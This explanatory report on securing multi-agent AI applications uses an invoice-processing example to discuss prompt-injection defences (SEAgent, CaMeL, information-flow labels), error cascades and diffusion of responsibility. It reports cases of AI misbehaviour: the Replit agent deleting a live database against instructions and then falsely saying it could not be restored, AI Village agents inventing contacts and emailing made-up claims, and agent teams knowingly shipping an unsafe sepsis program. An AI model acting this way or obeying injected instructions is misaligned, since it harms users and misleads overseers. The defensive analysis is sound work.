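Software outside the model allows a message only if the recipient's clearance is high enough:

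label(message) ≤ clearance(recipient)

Suppose the company gives the label 0 to anything a supplier may see, 1 to supplier records and 2 to staff records. The attacker's invoice from earlier, which demanded the full staff record in the confirmation, would then go through these steps:

| Step | Labels of the inputs | Label of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox agent summarizes the invoice | Invoice 0 | 0 |
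| Records agent checks the supplier and employee | Summary 0, supplier record 1, staff record 2 | 2 |
| Orchestrator requests a confirmation | Summary 0, records agent's answer 2 | 2 |
| Mail agent writes the message | Orchestrator's request 2 | 2 |
| Mail software checks the recipient | Message 2, supplier's clearance 0 | Blocked |

The attacker cannot get around the label by having an agent translate or paraphrase the record, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on how it words its output. The same check would stop the reply about the surgery, even though that case involved no attacker.

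Numbers are too simple for some cases. Two suppliers' bank details are equally secret, yet neither supplier may see the other's. A company can handle this by using the set of permitted readers as the label. The output's readers are then the people who may read every input:

readers(output) = readers(input₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(inputₙ)

A message that draws on both suppliers' details cannot go to either supplier. The mechanism can also track trust by giving each output the trust level of its least trusted input. The payment software can then reject instructions that depend on a stranger's text.

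Labels don't solve the problem of aggregation, because a combination of fragments that are all labeled 0 also gets the label 0, however much it reveals. As with combined permissions, someone would have to write a rule for that particular combination. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes leakage by composition as the outcome least addressed by controls on single steps.

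### SEAgent and the path of information

Ji and colleagues count any action the user's request didn't require as privilege escalation. Their system, SEAgent, guards against such actions indirectly, by looking for suspicious paths in a graph it draws as the agents work. The graph has a node for each user, agent, tool and database, and an arrow for each message or result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of forbidden patterns.

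In one example, a text message contains an instruction for the messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The graph then contains a path from the user through the messaging agent and the settings agent to the uninstall tool, and SEAgent blocks the last step. Tools have labels for what they act on, whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the operation is, and whether their results are private or trustworthy. One rule forbids any path to the email-sending tool from a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule.

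No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two sets of tests that plant instructions in tool results or retrieved documents. On one of them, AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8 percent of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool behind its own model. Attacks on IsolateGPT succeeded much more often, 43 to 55 percent of the time, when they came from documents its central planner retrieved.

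SEAgent also interfered less with ordinary work. The next table shows the share of correct tool calls on a reworked version of API-Bank, a set of everyday tasks.

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% |

IsolateGPT flagged 18 percent of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks, and SEAgent flagged none. In a separate test, SEAgent with its memory component switched on had 50 percent accuracy on two-tool tasks, compared with 74 percent for the unprotected agent.

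The evidence on teams of agents is more limited. Ji and colleagues tested attacks between agents only in case studies. Their multi-agent test of ordinary work used simulated tools and left out the labels and rules, so its good results can't show how much legitimate work the rules would block.

The perfect score also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their privileges only when an outside attacker prompts them. *Trilemma* and *PiSAs* contradict the second assumption. The email rule could still stop an accidental leak, because it depends only on the path, not the cause.

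In the invoice application, SEAgent's rules would stop payments as well as leaks, because one rule forbids sensitive write actions that follow unfiltered outside content, and every payment the company makes begins with an email from outside. The company could have SEAgent ask a person instead of refusing, but that person would then have to approve every payment.

### CaMeL and placeholders

Ji and colleagues explain that CaMeL, a defence from 2025, uses two models to keep outside text from changing an agent's plan. A privileged model sees only the user's request and plans the sequence of tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, but cannot call tools. An invoice could therefore supply an amount or an account number, but could not add a step that fetches a staff record for the supplier.

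An attacker can supply a false value to a CaMeL agent without changing its plan. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to give a homeowner's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID. The agent followed its plan exactly and let the attacker in. A forged account number on an invoice would work the same way, so the company still has to compare the number with the one on file.

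Placeholders extend this separation to secret data. The records agent's software returns a name such as "staff_record_1" in place of the record. The orchestrator can pass this name on without reading the record, so its own label stays low. Ordinary code checks the record's label before inserting the real value where a tool needs it. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), this approach reduces excess labelling while keeping firm guarantees about where data flows.

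*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) combines placeholders and labels in a system called FIDES and reports only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. But an agent sometimes has to read the data behind a placeholder. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that after an agent opens one untrusted placeholder without approval, hiding the others no longer helps, because the restriction already applies to the agent's whole context. The paper's agent, Prudentia, can use the labels and rules to plan how to open as few placeholders as possible.

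### Whether labels spread until nothing may be sent

Labels in the strict scheme can only rise, a problem known as label creep. In the invoice application, the orchestrator reads the records agent's answer before every payment, so even a legitimate confirmation that the company has paid $6,400 carries the label 2. The mail software would block it along with the stolen staff record, which has the same label.

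In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better arrangement of agents can limit the problem. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without a language model, and calculated the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central hub raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal arrangement for each task. Linking all the agents directly to one another did not raise it. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered the share, as did using more agents.

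This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to remove links. With direct links, the orchestrator doesn't have to read secrets, but each agent's reach grows. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that every added link also needs monitoring. A link that carries only fixed-format data avoids much of the conflict. If the records agent's confirmation goes straight to the payment software, as suggested earlier, the orchestrator doesn't have to read the staff record.

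Even the ideal arrangement left many calls with a high label. The simulated agents kept every label and nobody could lower one, so a real system could do better, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone isn't enough.

More precise tracking could help. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested 140 cases in which outside content had no influence on a sensitive action. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of them, while the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, flagged one. NeuroTaint also caught 37 of 40 cases in which content influenced an action indirectly, compared with 17 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which several sources covered the same topic, compared with nine for FIDES.

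The other reply is to allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that declassification lowers the label of selected information for a stated purpose, and that endorsement makes a similar exception for untrusted data. The yes-or-no answer suggested earlier, on whether an employee's department buys packaging, would need such an exception because the strict rule would give even that answer the label 2. The company therefore has to decide that the answer is safe to release.

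Exceptions for free text are harder. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a checker that compares an outgoing message with every record it might draw on, to detect paraphrases and coded references. Detecting these matters because El Yagoubi and colleagues found that matching fixed patterns caught only 18 percent of leaks.

In tests, methods for reducing leaks varied widely in how much they impaired agents' work. El Yagoubi and colleagues' filter on internal messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, while task success fell from 79 to 74 percent. Gupta and colleagues tried several filters on a single agent. The one that removed the fewest needed facts cut unneeded disclosures from 25 to 6 percent, but the share of needed facts that survived fell from 97 to 78 percent.

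The objection therefore holds for strict labels on agents that exchange free text, but it is weaker for routine work. A payment confirmation needs only the invoice number, the amount and the date. Ordinary code can copy these from the invoice and the payment system into a template, under a release rule the company has written once. The supplier who asks why an order is late is harder to answer this way, because no template covers a useful answer and the true explanation may be in a staff record.

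## Errors that spread and errors that coincide

An application can also do harm without an attacker or a leak. Suppose the packaging firm's $6,400 invoice arrives as a poor scan, and the inbox agent reads the amount as $9,400. The records agent confirms the supplier, the account and the department, but its task doesn't include checking the amount. The payments agent then pays $9,400, which is $3,000 too much but within its $10,000 limit. This is a cascading error, a wrong output that later agents accept and build on.

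Suppose the company has a second agent read every invoice, and it also reads the smudged figure as $9,400. This is a correlated error, in which several models are wrong in the same way. A check between the inbox agent and the payments agent can stop a cascading error, but having another model read the same scan adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The company needs a check that draws on different evidence, such as its own purchase order.

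### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a job takes ten steps and each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the steps fail independently and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance that the whole job succeeds is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a check after each step that catches and corrects 60 percent of errors. The failure rate per step falls from 5 to 2 percent, and the chance of success rises:

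(1 − 0.05 × 0.4)¹⁰ = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states similar assumptions for its bound on errors in agent teams: errors are independent, one surviving error ruins the result, and the detection rate stays the same. Real chains violate all three. A bad scan can cause trouble at several steps, so errors cluster on the same invoices, which raises the share of jobs that succeed. If the same 5 percent of invoices failed at every step, 95 percent of jobs would succeed, whereas if no invoice failed at more than one step, only half would. A later agent may also repair a mistake without any formal check, and a check may change something that was right. The figures of 60 and 82 percent show how quickly small error rates add up, but they aren't forecasts.

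### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1 percent of the time. In general, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain, the rate depends on the reviewers' miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their misses, ρ:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

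If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the share of missed errors from 10 to 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent.

The two calculations can be combined. The next table returns to the chain of ten steps and adds a second check at each one.

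| Checks after each step | Errors that get past the checks | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| One that misses 40% | 40% | 82% |
| Two that each miss 40%, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 87% |
| Two that each miss 40%, independent | 16% | 92% |

Correlation halves the benefit of the second check in this example, while the cost of running it stays the same.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

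In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, about 42 percent of the failures came from the system's design, such as vague roles, and about 37 percent from breakdowns between agents, such as one agent lacking context that another had. The rest came from poor verification or from stopping at the wrong time. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often such systems fail.

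Newer runs appear to fail in similar ways. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 types to more than 1,600 failed runs and found that the most common problems were agents ignoring another agent's input and agents verifying work incorrectly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in runs where agents exchanged several rounds of messages but reached a wrong result. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents have the same problems and still get the right result.

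*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cascade in a forecasting task. The later agents in the chain never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain ended with a confident probability. A separate problem is that agents can notice a mistake and leave it for another agent to handle.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with matched computing budgets. Measured by failed tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator reviewed their work. These larger figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused,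 based on the text the agents produced, rather than counting failed tasks.

*Biological Motifs* cites the larger figure in support of its theorem but inadvertently shows why the figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. Under the paper's assumptions, a team of *n* independent agents can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent. The 260 combinations used no more than four agents, so the ratio could be at most four.

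The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, which divides into separate lookups, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63 percent of the time and single agents 35 percent. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, the teams succeeded 28 percent of the time and single agents 57 percent. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the computing budget used for coordination, not to spreading errors.

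### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 of the models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. In a larger set with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for guesses. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a company can't assume that better models will be more independent checkers.

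These percentages describe how often two wrong answers match, so they can't stand in for ρ in the formula above. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

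effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. This small difference weakens the case for proposals to make business systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, such as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

Some answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, though those people often disagreed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

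In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, where answers are less open to dispute. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a larger group fails together, so a company with three reviewers has to count the errors that all three miss.

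### Whether mixing models helps

Using models from different families makes their errors somewhat less alike. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same claims and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was barely lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

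Under the formula, a more diverse pair of reviewers can be less reliable. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 percent of errors get past both. Replacing one of them with a reviewer from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, 5.1 percent will get past both.

Chen found that a diverse group of models beats repeated answers from one model when the models are about equally good. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task, and those with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. The invoice company uses models from two vendors because one is cheap, so it shouldn't count the mix as a safety measure.

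Comparing the invoice with the purchase order is a better second check. A smudge on the scan can't change the order, and ordinary code can compare the two amounts. An employee may have entered the order incorrectly, but that mistake is unlikely to match the misread figure.

### The contact list that never existed

Using different models offers even less protection when the agents talk to one another. In the AI Village, an experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. In spring 2025, four agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were organizing an event in San Francisco.

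AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts that OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet then created an empty file named after the list. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk.

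Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours and blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another. One model invented the list and the others accepted it, so this was a cascading error, and differences between the models could have helped only if the agents had formed their views separately. The agents also tended to save o3's inventions in their memory files, where a false statement can remain after the conversation ends.

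Tekofsky warns that the Village proves such things can happen but does not measure how often they do. The models are also old, and GPT-5.2, which joined later in 2025, had not shown o3's tendency to invent resources.

### Permissions set the price of a mistake

The contact list took up the agents' time but did outsiders little harm. A later mistake in the Village reached strangers. The agents had built a tool to help people find poverty benefits and were asking charities to adopt it. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported one charity's refusal to the other agents but added that the charity had "validated" the tool. The Claude agents then repeated and embellished this claim in tens of emails. According to Tekofsky, they tried to send about 300 emails promoting this tool and a game, most of which contained made-up claims. Only dozens arrived, because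 the other addresses didn't exist.

The original misreading caused harm only because the agents had permission to send email as well as write notes to each other. Security specialists call the extent of possible damage the "blast radius". In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says this radius can grow significantly once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems.

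In the invoice application, the misread amount is easy to correct while it is only in the inbox agent's summary, because the company can discard the summary and read the invoice again. Once the payments agent pays, the company has to ask the supplier for the $3,000 back. The strictest checks therefore belong directly before the agents that can pay, delete or publish, which is also where a person's approval is most useful.

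Deleting data can be even worse than overpaying. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives after he told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrote that the database couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function. Although the incident involved only one agent and so wasn't a cascade between agents, it shows that an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do when it ignores an instruction. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

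### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, and it saved Lemkin's data. It works well for data that the company controls, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. It can't unsend an email, and it can't retrieve a payment unless the bank or the recipient cooperates. The invoice company could hold approved payments until the end of the day, so that if somebody noticed an error at noon, the company could correct it before any money was sent.

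Restoring one database may leave copies of the error elsewhere. If a wrong amount has reached the accounts, the confirmation email and an agent's memory, the company has to correct all three. To find the copies, it needs a record of which outputs each agent used.

### Structured hand-offs

In a structured hand-off, agents pass each other fixed fields instead of free text, and ordinary software rejects any message with a missing or invalid field. In the AI Village, the software could have required a link to the contact list and a count of its entries, which would have caught the empty file. This kind of check would not catch the misread invoice, because $9,400 is a valid amount.

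*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested such hand-offs in a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the roles in eight arrangements and gave them 673 multiple-choice questions. Structured hand-offs raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on programming questions but by less than 4 points on logic questions. In a few arrangements, accuracy fell slightly.

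A chain of three Claude agents gained the most, rising from 61 to 98 percent on the programming questions. The hand-offs can't explain most of that gain, because when Claude was the planner in a structured chain, 96 percent of its first answers were already correct, compared with 54 percent when it worked alone. Something else about the new set-up evidently improved its answers before the first hand-off.

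Other figures in the study provide better evidence that later agents catch mistakes. In the two structured chains that began with GPT-4o, the planner gave 213 wrong answers to 526 exam questions, but only 84 of the final answers were wrong. The later agents cut the number of wrong answers by about 60 percent. They also rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, with rates between 0.25 and 1.9 percent depending on the model and role.

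Barrak concludes that most of the remaining failures begin with the planner. This is hard to establish because the study attributes a failure to the planner whenever the planner, executor and critic are all wrong. All three received the same question, so the executor and critic might have made the same mistake without the planner's answer. Distinguishing a cascading error from a correlated one would require testing the executor and critic on the question alone.

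The structured chains cost two to three times as much as single models. On each of the three question sets, the best chain beat the best single model by about one point or less. For the invoice company, being able to check each field with ordinary software is a stronger reason to use structured hand-offs than these gains in accuracy.

### Planting errors in the whole application

Fault injection plants a known error in the assembled system and tracks how far it spreads, which testing each agent separately can't show. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a marked error into the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In systems arranged as a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time, so a check at any hand-off had a chance to stop it.

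The invoice company could do this with a copy of its application connected to a dummy bank. It would plant wrong amounts, wrong account numbers and false reports that a check had passed, then record the last step each error reached. If it planted 300 errors and none led to a payment, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such errors would lead to one. The result would apply only to the kinds of error it had planted.

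The same method can measure whether two reviewers make the same mistakes. The company gives both the same 100 planted errors, without letting either see the other's answers. Suppose each misses ten. Independent reviewers would share about one miss on average. If they share six, the correlation is about 0.56, and a third reviewer of the same kind would probably add little.

On live invoices, the company doesn't know the right answers in advance. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that an account number matches the one on file and also that it doesn't, they certainly share an error. When the researchers applied this test to models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, it exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't expose the rest, because a model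 that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, says that any agent needs re-testing after a software update, and that a new model version can fundamentally change how the whole system behaves. The invoice company would have to repeat these tests whenever vendor A or vendor B replaced a model, even if its own software hadn't changed.

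## Diffusion of responsibility among agents

An error can also survive when an agent notices it but leaves it to others. Suppose the records agent checks the misread invoice and sees in the supplier's file that the packaging firm has never charged more than $7,000. Checking the amount isn't part of its task, so it confirms the other details and doesn't mention the $9,400. If the same model had been handling the whole invoice alone, it might have stopped to ask about the amount.

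Diffusion of responsibility, as a behaviour, occurs when an agent that would prevent a harm alone fails to do so in a team. Establishing it therefore requires comparing how the agent acts alone and in a team. If the model would also ignore an odd amount when working alone, the problem is its skill or care, and reorganising the team may not solve it.

### Bystanders and blame

Diffusion of responsibility is a concept from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had people overhear what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Some believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could. Those who thought others could hear felt less responsible and were slower to report the emergency. An introductory psychology page, *bystander apathy*, reports that 85 percent responded when they thought they were the only witness,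 and 31 percent when they thought there were four others.

These figures describe individuals, and a group can be more likely to help than any one of its members. If five real bystanders each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, at least one would help 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), almost as often as a lone witness. The group's chance is the one that matters to a company, because only one agent in the team has to prevent the harm.

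"Diffusion of responsibility" has a second meaning, which concerns blame. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure.

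Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out this kind of diffusion only if, on every path, one agent eventually can choose any of the possible outcomes alone. They call this an "elected dictatorship". With two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The proof covers decisions that agents make in turn, knowing all the earlier choices, so it does not apply to a majority vote by paper ballot.

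Separation of duties creates diffusion of blame by design. If a payment needs both the records agent's confirmation and the payments agent's action, either agent could have stopped a wrong payment, so both are responsible for it. A company could avoid this only by letting one agent decide alone, which separation of duties exists to prevent. Diffusion of blame is therefore compatible with a well-run system, as long as each agent still does its part. Behavioural diffusion occurs when an agent fails to do its part.

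### Teams that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem modelled on a US enforcement case, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team wrote a program. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

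On the consulting tasks, the single agents scored 2.9 points higher than the teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which scored highly and were more common among single agents, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

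Some behaviour in the transcripts resembles bystanding. When some consulting agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored these agents and then left them out of later emails. In one run of a news recommendation task, a coder designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without comment.

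In another run, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while a second wrote code that ranked misinformation first. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. Neither agent had seen the other's work, so neither had knowingly ignored the problem.

### One agent against a team of nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of such gaps. The standard team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders couldn't message one another, but they could all edit the files in a shared workspace. The researchers compared this team with a single coder assigned the whole task, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

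In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be:

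(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget allowed at most 14 treatments, enough for half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. On Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 1 on Sonnet 4.6 and 5 on Opus 4.1.

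The second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which misinformation attracted the most views. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

### Testing, noticing and fixing

Responsibility can diffuse at two stages. An agent responsible for one module may never run the finished program and so never see that it misses patients, or it may see the failures and treat them as someone else's responsibility. To measure both, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read each run's transcripts and record, with a supporting quotation for each entry, whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, observed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. On Mythos Preview, teams did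 all three less often than single agents, even though a team had nine agents that could have acted.

The researchers then estimated how much of the safety gap these behaviours explain. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24.1 points. They compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, and the advantage fell to 18.4 points. It fell to 16.8 when the runs were also alike in whether an agent had observed harm, and to 3.9 when they were alike in whether an agent had attempted a fix. The behaviours therefore account for this share of the advantage:

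(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

Most of the drop came at the last step, which suggests that noticing a failure does little good unless an agent acts on it. But the 84 percent figure is weaker evidence than the gap in safety. The researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams, so the arrangement caused that gap. They didn't assign the testing and fixing, so some other feature of a run, such as a manager's unusually clear instructions, could have produced both more fixes and a safer program.

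The same behaviours explained only 16 percent of the single agent's advantage on the news task, and even that could be due to chance. Teams observed harm in about 7 percent of news runs, compared with 27 percent of sepsis runs, so agents had few known problems to ignore. Diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation of the news results, although it explains the sepsis results well.

### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

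Most of the obvious remedies didn't reliably close the sepsis gap. The researchers required a separate reviewer, another coder or the manager to approve each module, but this failed even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed, as did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any problem in any module.

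Giving that responsibility to one coder worked much better. This designated safety lead could change any file and had to ensure that the finished program met the safety goal. In another version, before dividing the work, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and shared the document with every coder. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the standard team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points.

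| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

Only the document and the lead together worked reliably across the models. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or fixed the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why it adds to the lead's effect.

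With Mythos Preview, the standard team caught at most 16 percent of cases on average, since the best arrangement added 84 points and no program can catch more than 100 percent. The single agent, 59 points above the standard team, caught at most about 75 percent. Matching a single agent would therefore still have left the program far short of its safety goal.

On the news task, 12.4 points separated the team from a single agent. Adding the lead alone closed only 1.5 points of that gap on average, while adding the document and the lead together closed 8.5. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead who had authority over the team and stood outside the normal chain of delegation raised the proposals' ethics score above the single agent's.

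### Other models and other kinds of team

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, because Anthropic's software for running agents was the easiest to use. Shen and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini and found no consistent gap. This is only mildly reassuring, since GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone. They also found that with Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but didn't shrink on the news task. The large sepsis gaps on later Claude models show that newer models haven't eliminated the problem, but they aren't evidence that it returned, because they came from a different set-up.

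*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers evidence that other vendors' agents also hold back. It studied teams in which each agent serves a different user. In one test, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause. The study measured how much valuable work the group completed, not safety, and unlike the agents it tested, the invoice agents all serve one company.

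The experiment's built-in conflict between goals is another reason for caution. Every sepsis program had to fail at something, and the experiment measured which failure the agents chose. Paying $9,400 for a $6,400 invoice serves none of the company's goals, so an agent has less reason to let it pass. A milder conflict may still arise if the orchestrator's instructions stress paying suppliers on time, because querying an invoice delays payment.

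These experiments hardly varied the agents' permissions, which is their most important limit for a company whose agents have different permissions. A coder who saw a fault in another module could usually fix it. In the invoice application, the records agent can't change a payment and can only tell the orchestrator about the amount. Narrow permissions might make diffusion worse, because an agent may conclude that it can't do anything about a problem, not just that the problem isn't its task. They might also help, if an agent that can't fix a problem is more inclined to report it. Neither Shen's nor Srinivasan's experiments can settle this.

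### The safety lead and least privilege

A lead agent with the power to correct anything would undo much of the invoice application's design. It would have to read supplier and staff records, change payments and rewrite outgoing mail, so it alone would hold the permissions that the company had divided among several agents. It would also have to read the invoices, where a hostile supplier could place instructions for it.

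Least privilege gives little protection if a sufficiently broad task can justify any access. Arguing that this lead's task needs all of its access therefore doesn't resolve the conflict, which disappears only if the lead can do its job with less power.

In the sepsis experiment, the benefit may have come more from giving one agent a clear duty to check the whole system than from its power to edit. The coders already had tools to edit the shared files, so becoming the lead changed an agent's instructions more than its permissions. The researchers also counted messages asking another agent to fix something as attempted fixes.

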